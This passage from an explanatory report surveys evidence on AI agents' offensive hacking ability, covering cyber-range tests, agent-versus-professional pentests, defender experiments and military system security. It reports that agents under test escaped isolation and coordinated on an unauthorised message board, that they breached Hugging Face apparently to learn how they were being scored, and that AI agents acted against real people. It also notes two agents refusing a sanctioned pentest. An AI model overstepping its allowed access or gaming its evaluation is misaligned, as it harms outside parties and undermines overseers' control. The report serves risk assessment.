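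Both accounts can be true, because breaking one part of a protected system is easier than defeating all its defences. In Irregular's browser test, for example, Astra ran code in the browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, which an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape. XBOW did get through every layer of Chrome's defences in October 2026, though a human researcher was working with the agents.

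### When the target gives false answers

None of the web tests above included a defender who reacted to the agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested one form of defence, giving the agent false information. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, attacked a deliberately vulnerable online shop. Half of the 450 runs were normal, and in the other half a program between the shop and the agent changed some of the shop's replies.

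In one version, the agent could use SQL injection to log in without a password. The attack worked on the server, but the program replaced the reply with a message saying the email or password was invalid. The agents typically took 14 more actions than in the matching normal runs, many of them repeats. None of the models produced a supported report of the flaw, although the same attack written in a different encoding would have got past the program.

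Deception worked less well when the agent could check the evidence another way. In a second version, the program removed a password hash from the first login token the agent received, but a later login returned the complete token. Agents correctly reported the hash in 44 of the 45 altered runs where they obtained it.

The SQL injection result depends on a defender who can recognise the attack, and that defender could block it instead. The agents had only 40 tool calls per run, far fewer than a determined attacker would use. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can exploit a flaw without realising that it has succeeded, which would not happen in a test where the target always answers truthfully.

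Avoiding detection is a separate skill, and newer models have improved less at it. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

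## Tests and intrusions on whole networks

An attacker who breaks into one web server usually still has to find and break into a series of other machines to reach the data or controls that matter. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides such an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, a stable foothold, theft of credentials (passwords and other login secrets), higher privileges, lateral movement and the final objective, typically control of the organisation's whole Windows network. Bounty hunters rarely go beyond initial access.

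Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, concludes that a leading AI model can now carry out a full attack sequence against a real network without human help. The firm sells cyber services and argues in the same publication that the United States must speed up its work on AI attack and defence, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Government tests support much of the conclusion, but the test conditions were easier than those an attacker might face.

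### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Most of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises. Britain's AISI has one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnets, or sections of a network. Experts placed flaws in it that form a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain, according to an estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

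The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

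Long chains are hard because errors accumulate. If an agent passes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that passes 90% of steps would finish a 32-step attack only 3% of the time. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks.

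Such a jump followed within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3. With only ten runs each, two equally good versions would produce a gap as large as 3 to 6 in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed to complete, so the improvement was probably real.

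These results are much better evidence about lateral movement than bounty records are, because the agent had to cross several machines and subnets and build on what it had learned many steps earlier. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. But Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

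Models that anyone can download are some months behind closed models. GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 per run, got about as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run but did worse than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5.

### Industrial controls

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it at first, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted at the time that no model had. Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack the machinery or whether industrial equipment is harder for agents than office networks.

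The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so at least one model can get through the office network and then complete an attack on simulated industrial controls.

One simulated plant is weak evidence of how an agent would handle unfamiliar equipment. Some industrial and military devices use software and protocols with no public documentation, so a model may have learned little about them in training. The agent would have to learn by experimenting, and a wrong command could stop a machine and alert its operators. In Cooling Tower, the agent could make such mistakes without consequences.

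### A network with no planted route

The designers of both those ranges deliberately included a route through. AISI left no deliberate route in its hardest range, Zero Energy, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

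The company's corporate, management and research networks each have their own Active Directory forest, a separate installation of the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software scans for malicious programs. The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network, but the agent has no login for it. It has to recover the password hash of the research network's administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the agents nothing but this objective.

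| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

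The agent succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. An agent with a true rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even 78% would be a large advance on Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 in April, which was on a much easier network.

How the agents succeeded matters at least as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view, common in 2025, that agents mainly match known patterns such as reflected XSS.

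Irregular found a similar improvement in its own tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the short network-attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In longer scenarios that required planning and recovery from failures, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a single target and is relevant mainly to the second criterion.

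Several features made the range easier than a well-run real network. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot do this, but a state with its own model could.

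The range's small size and tidiness could have helped or hindered the agents. It had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that give intruders a way into most organisations. It also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual for a company today. But an isolated network that cannot rely on outside services might look more like Zero Energy than like a typical business.

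### Segmentation

AISI intended the agents to break into Zero Energy's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let them skip that first step. From their starting machine, they could send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services and the domain controllers, the servers that check logins.

The agents did not have to find a way through the outward-facing machines, though they might have been able to. The results therefore provide little evidence of how agents would cope with strict segmentation, where the boundary between zones works as designed.

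This should not reassure defenders much, though. Specialists spent five months on a small network, and a government agency reviewed the design, but they still left a hole in one of its boundaries. An organisation that has been changing its firewall rules for 20 years has probably left more. Segmentation restricts lateral movement only where its rules are correct, and agents are good at trying every rule.

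An air gap is a different obstacle because there is no connecting router that could be misconfigured. AISI's agents started with a network connection to their targets in all three ranges, so none of them had to cross an air gap.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, had ten professionals and several agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks instead of a simulation. The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. The professionals and agents all had accounts with a student's permissions. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the agents' first ten hours.

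Each valid flaw earned points for its severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Participants who only confirmed that a flaw existed scored less than those who exploited it. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, a supervising model sends out other agents and a separate component checks their findings.

| Place out of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
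|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck during reconnaissance.

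GPT-5 finished 7th, 11th and 15th, depending on the software around it. This spread supports Booz Allen's argument that testing a model by itself understates the risk. On XBOW's 104 challenges, the surrounding software mattered less with newer models, and the same may be true elsewhere.

Eight of the ten professionals found that a remote-control program called TinyPilot let them run commands on Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed this because it worked through text commands and struggled with the program's graphical interface. It reported some minor configuration faults there and moved on. It also reported logging in to systems with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

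Using text commands sometimes gave ARTEMIS an advantage. Professionals gave up on one old server because their browsers would not open its outdated encrypted connection, but ARTEMIS set its tool to ignore the problem and broke in.

The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could exploit the flaws once it had hints, so its main difficulty was finding where to look.

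The best professionals were also more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw immediately and look for another. That would be a serious weakness in a real intrusion, but the scoring may have encouraged it by rewarding the discovery of separate flaws and setting no distant target. In Zero Energy a year later, newer models given a single distant target did keep going.

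The university's defenders knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would have blocked in a real attack. The sample was too small for statistical tests, so ARTEMIS's second place is a rough indication of how it compares with professionals.

The US research organisation RAND gave people up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some background in security. In a later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. A person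 intervened only when a process hung.

Both the models and the way people used them had changed since the first study, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The distinction hardly matters for a novice attacker, who can now buy both. One model also used progress that another had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one easier.

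### Defenders who respond

Sperisen and colleagues argue that exercises with passive targets are becoming too easy to be a useful measure of the best models, and that tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Even Zero Energy had only automatic protection, with no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm or remove an intruder.

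Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an early test of this kind, with AI agents on both sides. Working undisturbed, the attacking agent took over all 16 machines in a scenario modelled on military intelligence operations. When they added a defending agent that monitored the network, changed its settings and responded to intrusions, the attacker took over none.

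In a second scenario, an ordinary company network, the defending agent made the attacker three times slower and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. Across all scenarios with defenders, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 55%.

These figures probably overstate what an alert defender would achieve. In one arrangement, the defending agent could log in to every machine with full privileges and start securing them during the attack. Some of the benefit must have come from repairing weak machines, which an organisation could do without noticing an intruder. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they work mainly for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents, and for CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises to military and government clients.

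Few real organisations would let a program change every machine at will, because it might break something that staff or customers depend on. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

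One of the test's failures suggests that noticing an attack is not enough to stop it. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. But the smaller model never replaced the compromised passwords, and it locked itself out of a system it was supposed to protect. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

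The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer attacking agents might do better against defenders like these. But in Irregular's tests, Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, so its success in Zero Energy does not show how it would have done against an alert security team.

### Break-ins at real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack that lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying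 to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) emphasises that the agents worked together to pursue goals none could have achieved alone. Tests of a single agent may therefore underestimate what a large group can do. According to Booz Allen, the attack also used previously unknown flaws.

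This is the best public evidence that agents can get out of one organisation's systems and into another's without a person directing them. OpenAI says its stronger model, Astra, was not involved. The agents were also attacking one particular company, whereas XBOW's agent on HackerOne could move on to an easier target. But Hugging Face runs its platform on the internet, so the agents did not have to get into a closed network.

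According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In August, AISI reported that its own agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted the agents' internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

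Attackers have also used agents deliberately. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an AI system had carried out most of a large espionage campaign. Booz Allen cites reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

In a broader assessment on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testers with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. CyberScoop reported that the agency believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

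Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made much the same argument three weeks earlier. He attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, which attackers could now find and exploit on a vast scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a week after it had described the attacks as familiar. The two statements are compatible because the November assessment describes what attackers were doing with cheap and often older tools, while Zero Energy shows what the newest models can do with their safeguards off. If open models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, ordinary attackers could have similar abilities by mid-2027.

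The NCSC's evidence is also limited to intrusions that somebody has noticed. Criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves eventually, but a state that wants to keep access to a network for use in a future war has strong reason to stay hidden. If an agent maintained that access undetected, the intrusion would be missing from the NCSC's figures.

The tests do not show whether an agent can stay hidden and keep its access for long. AISI's agents could set off any number of alarms in The Last Ones without losing points, and a run in Zero Energy succeeded as soon as the agent had the administrator's password hash. The agent did not have to keep its access while staff changed passwords, replaced machines and installed updates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run lasted 15 hours, while an intruder preparing for a war might have to stay hidden for months or years.

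## What is known about military networks and weapon systems

Public evidence about military systems is older and scarcer than the evidence about AI agents. Most of it comes from the United States, and nearly all the testers were human. It covers public military websites far more than internal military networks or weapon systems with embedded computers, although an attacker would gain least from breaking into the websites.

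### Public websites

The US Defense Department ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in April and May 2016. According to the department's *Hack the Pentagon Fact Sheet* (2016), the exercise covered five public websites, including defense.gov. HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants, who filed 1,189 reports, the first of them 13 minutes after the start. The department accepted 138 reports (12%) as valid and unique. The exercise cost $150,000, about half of which was paid to participants, or roughly $540 per accepted report.

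Despite the low acceptance rate, the five websites averaged nearly 28 valid reports each, for flaws that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. About 250 people filed reports on these sites, so many of them probably found the same flaws, which would have lowered the acceptance rate.

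The department then repeated the exercise on other systems. The counts below for these later exercises come from HackerOne's *Hack The Army Results Are In*, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released* (2018), HackerOne's *Announcing Hack the Army 3.0 Results*, and The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*.

| Exercise | Targets | Reports | Valid reports |
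|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon (2016) | Five public websites | 1,189 | 138 |
| Hack the Army (2016) | Army recruiting websites | 416 | About 118 |
| Hack the Marine Corps (2018) | Public Marine Corps websites | Not given | Over 150 |
| Hack the Army 3.0 | Army systems | Not given | 238 |
| Hack U.S. (2022) | Publicly accessible systems across the department | 648 | 349 |

In Hack the Army 3.0, 102 of the 238 flaws found (43%) were of high or critical severity, compared with 28% across HackerOne in the year to June 2025. Military websites were evidently no harder to break into than many commercial ones, at least for bug hunters with permission and an incentive to look.

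Since November 2016 the department has also had a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports all year round but does not pay for them. It opened on HackerOne, according to the company's *Hackers Wanted*. It covered only public websites until January 2021, when the department extended it to all its publicly accessible systems, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, a page by the DoD Cyber Crime Center, which runs the programme. PortSwigger's *US Department of Defense expands vulnerability disclosure program* lists public-facing networks, radio-based communications, connected devices and industrial controls among the additions. By 2022 the programme covered hundreds of thousands of systems (HackerOne, 2022).

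The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *2025 Annual Report* lists weapon systems among the things the programme helps protect. But outsiders may test only publicly accessible systems, so the programme's record provides little evidence about weapons on closed networks.

By April 2026 the programme had received 59,698 reports, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). The centre describes these as vulnerabilities, but the same running total passed 50,000 when it announced its 50,000th report, so the total must include reports that turned out to be wrong. The centre classed 33,086 of the reports, or 55%, as actionable. That share is only approximate because the centre must have reclassified or added older reports. The actionable total rose by 1,251 after the centre's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026), while the total for all reports rose by only 717.

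In April the most common vulnerability class was information disclosure, in which a system reveals something it should keep private. Violations of secure design principles, faulty access control and cross-site scripting (XSS) came next. XSS had ranked third in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes July 2025* (2025) and was not among the top five in February 2026.

### Have agents reported flaws there?

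The Defense Department has not said whether any of these reports came from AI agents. Its bulletins name a "researcher of the month" by username, which does not show what tools the researcher used. XBOW did much of its 2025 work in unpaid programmes with large scopes. The department's programme is also unpaid and has a large scope, so someone has very likely used an agent on it.

The programme's figures suggest that agents were not sending most of its reports by spring 2026. It received 4,456 reports in 2025, or about 370 a month, but roughly 315 a month from January to April 2026, when submissions across all HackerOne programmes were growing quickly. The mix of flaws reported also looks different from what the 2025 hackbots found, which was mostly XSS, though newer agents find a wider range. The lack of payment may have kept away people who run agents for profit.

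The individual reports are more relevant to agents than the totals. In July 2025 several researchers submitted critical reports about a published flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which organisations use for remote access. In April 2026 the critical reports concerned a published flaw that could let an outsider run code on a server hosting Grafana, a program for displaying data. Both are commercial products, so an agent would not need special knowledge of the military to recognise them.

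Defence contractors have a parallel programme for their own public systems. According to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, the programme processed 128 actionable reports in 2025, and the most common types of vulnerability were information disclosure, insecure design and XSS. Contractors' security matters because they hold weapon designs and some weapons connect to their networks.

The future of the paid exercises is less certain. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took them over, planned a continuous bounty that could check every public-facing system for a newly discovered flaw in under 72 hours. The government has since dissolved the Defense Digital Service, the team that ran the bounties. The Cyber Crime Center inherited Hack the Pentagon and has requested funding for it in the fiscal 2028 budget.

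### Internal networks

A flaw in a public website is useful in a war mainly if it lets an attacker reach other systems. In Hack the Army, a researcher started at goarmy.com, the Army's recruiting site, and combined two flaws to reach an internal Defense Department website that normally required special credentials. According to HackerOne, the route led through an open proxy, a server that forwards requests without properly restricting where they go. Federal News Network reported that the researcher could get through without alerting the Army's defenders.

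This 2016 case is the best public evidence that web flaws can matter to military networks, because the researcher started with only the access any visitor has, but it is a single case. HackerOne says the researcher reached an internal website, while Federal News Network says it was an internal network, so it is unclear how far the researcher could have gone. Neither reports access to systems that command forces or control weapons.

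Most tests of internal systems start from inside the network. According to the U.S. Army's *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network security*, testers must pass background and citizenship checks before they receive privileged access to such systems. Most of these private bounties also require testers to connect through a virtual private network (VPN) that records their activity.

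In January 2017, 80 vetted researchers from the security company Synack began testing a system that moves files between sensitive military networks. They spent more than 2,500 hours on it and found "a number of extremely critical issues", according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). A segmented network still has to pass some files between zones, so the system that passes them is part of the boundary. *Hack the Pentagon* does not report whether any of the flaws would have let an intruder cross it.

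Another Synack team tested the Air Force's main system for maintenance records to find out what would happen if an insider "went rogue", according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Friendly “White Hat” Hacking Aims to Strengthen Logistics IT Systems*. The testers therefore had the access of authorised users, and their results cannot show how hard it would have been for an outsider to gain that access.

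Hack the Proxy came closer to testing what an outside attacker would face, because it covered the proxies, VPNs and virtual desktops that connect remote users to the department's networks. Hunters found one critical flaw, nine high-severity flaws and 21 of medium or low severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command’s Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. The organisers did not explain the ratings. A serious flaw in a gateway could matter a great deal, or it could only help someone write a more convincing fraudulent link, as with the GlobalProtect flaw that XBOW found.

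The public record contains almost nothing about classified networks. Synack's chief executive, Jay Kaplan, told eWeek that the company simulated classified systems in unclassified environments and that most details of its military work were private.

General assessments of military networks have been unfavourable. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that "the adversary is in our networks". *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes that warning. It also reports that the Pentagon's own test office, known as DOT&E after its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had found some networks unable to keep their critical functions going under cyberattack. DOT&E's review of fiscal 2017 found that some network defences had improved but that problems with installing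 security updates persisted, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*.

### Aircraft and satellites

Weapons contain many computers, and some do jobs that computers on an office network don't, such as controlling engines, aiming missiles and keeping a pilot's oxygen at the right level. But GAO found that weapon systems share many weaknesses with ordinary computers, because they use commercial and open-source software, rely on standard protections such as firewalls and are operated by people.

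GAO uses a car to illustrate the danger. In 2015, researchers studied a Jeep Cherokee until they understood its software and the internal network that links its components. They then broke in remotely through an internet-connected part, which let them shut off the engine and control the brakes. The researchers could study the Jeep for as long as they liked, but few attackers can do that with a fighter aircraft.

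The Air Force has let vetted hackers test parts of the F-15 fighter jet. In November 2018 a team tested an F-15 system without physical access to it and found 22 software flaws (The Register, *US military swoops into DEF CON seeking a few good hackers*). In August 2019 seven hackers spent two days in a Las Vegas hotel suite testing the hardware of the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, which collects data from the jet's cameras and sensors in flight. They found flaws that could have shut the station down completely (Marks, 2019, *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet*). Some were flaws from the earlier test that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix.

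RallyPoint's *How hackers breached an Air Force system* quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, as saying that the hackers got in through features the manufacturers did not know were in their supply chain, such as ports that nobody had disabled. Leftover features are also common on websites, and agents are good at trying every one. But the hackers in Las Vegas had the device on a table. An enemy would have needed a route to it, and would then have disabled a system that collects data, without gaining control of the aircraft.

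The most realistic public exercise for satellites was the final of the Hack-A-Sat contest in August 2023. Five teams competed to break into Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit that was built as a target for hackers. The contest showed that outsiders can attack a satellite's software while it is in space. Because the organisers gave the teams their connection to Moonlighter, the contest could not show how hard it is to reach an operational military satellite.

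### The 2018 GAO study

GAO's auditors read official test teams' reports on selected weapon systems tested between 2012 and 2017, including at least one from each military service. They also interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes, chosen to cover the services and to include heavily networked systems. They did not attack any weapons themselves. GAO left out the weapons' names and many technical details to keep the published version unclassified.

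Nearly all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapons from carrying out their missions. The weapons were still under development, usually at a late stage, so their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

In the best-known case, a team of two people needed one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw. A third displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

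The testers mostly used simple methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. In one system, unencrypted internal messages let an ordinary user read an administrator's login details. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the new team used the same flaws to take control.

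These weaknesses support the view that web results carry over to military systems. Default passwords and exposed login details are among the easiest weaknesses for testing agents to find, and the agents of 2026 can do much more. If a weapon's internal defences were this weak, an agent that reached them would probably not need a previously unknown flaw to get past them.

The test records also include evidence on whether an intruder can stay hidden, a question the AI tests on simulated networks mostly left open. One team operated for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. On one system the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a different system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

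That would help an agent that needs many attempts. But in some cases, just scanning a weapon system made parts of it shut down, and one team had to stop testing for safety reasons. This might not matter to an attacker who wanted to cause an immediate failure, but one who wanted to wait inside the system for months could lose access or break something that even inattentive operators would investigate.

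### What the officials objected to

Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never been tested, told GAO that their weapons were secure. They cited lists of the protections they had installed, but GAO reported that testers had routinely defeated such protections where programmes had set them up badly.

Officials from one programme raised a better objection, that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design. The test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected this, saying that the extra help made up for the testers' limits on time and money, which enemies do not share.

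Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a state could spend years spying on a weapon's manufacturer and might learn as much as the testers were told. But that spying could also fail. The tests therefore show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get that information.

GAO distinguishes three starting positions. An insider has an account and physical access. A near-sider has physical access but no account, like someone on a tour of a ship. A remote user has neither. One weapon in the study kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against insiders and near-siders. GAO does not say how many of the tests began from each position, so the case of one hour and one day does not show how long a foreign hacker would need.

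The gap matters because an attack has to succeed at both stages. If a is the chance of reaching a weapon's computers and c is the chance of taking control once there, the attack succeeds with probability a × c. GAO's evidence suggests that c was high for many weapons but provides much less information about a. If, for illustration, a is 5% and c is 90%, the attack works 4.5% of the time. An agent that always took control once inside would raise this only to 5%, while one that doubled the chance of getting in would raise it to 9%.

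Limits on the testing could also have made weapons look safer than they were. Test teams generally used the methods of unskilled to moderately skilled attackers and looked for the easiest way in, so they did not list every flaw. They usually left out industrial controls and counterfeit parts. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon used, and another was not allowed to go through classified networks. A real attacker might have found an easier route through either. GAO's figures therefore have errors in both directions, and the public version does not show which is larger.

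### Evidence since 2018

The Defense Department had already begun to respond, issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guides between 2014 and GAO's study. There is little public evidence on how well they worked.

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (June 2025) examined 24 of the department's business computer programmes. Two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, and four had no plan to meet the 2027 deadline for adopting zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. None of these programmes is a weapon system, but GAO warned in a 2018 study that business systems sometimes share networks with weapons.

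DOT&E is the natural source for newer findings because the law requires it to test major weapons before mass production and report to Congress every year. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, writes that DOT&E admitted in its fiscal 2024 report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new threats, including cyberattacks. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the office was using military training and exercises to get more realistic data, and that testing in commercial cloud systems remained difficult.

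The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March 2026. In it, DOT&E writes that it lacks the data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own cyber operations, could keep working under cyberattack. The assessment repeats recommendations from the two previous annual reports. If DOT&E cannot yet assess these systems, outsiders have little basis for confident claims about other military systems.

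The public may also learn less in future. The Defense Department has removed links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, saying this would strengthen operational security, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The files were still online when POGO checked, and it saved copies.

The detailed public findings about weapons are from 2012 to 2017. A weapon can stay in service for decades, so some of the flaws they describe may still exist, though the department may equally have repaired most of them. Attackers now have AI agents, which the test teams of that period did not.

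### Two attacks that worked

Tests can only suggest what an attacker would achieve, but two state operations show what it took to get into a closed industrial site and a communications network that armed forces used.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The program crossed the plant's air gap on removable drives that people carried in, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Its makers needed several previously unknown flaws in Windows and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and they probably tested it on similar centrifuges.

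On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked Viasat, a US satellite company. They entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, moved to the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working across Europe, including some that served the Ukrainian military, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

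| | Stuxnet | Viasat |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Several years | Not publicly known |
| Access route | Removable drives carried across an air gap | Remote-access appliance, then lateral movement |
| Effect | Damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems |
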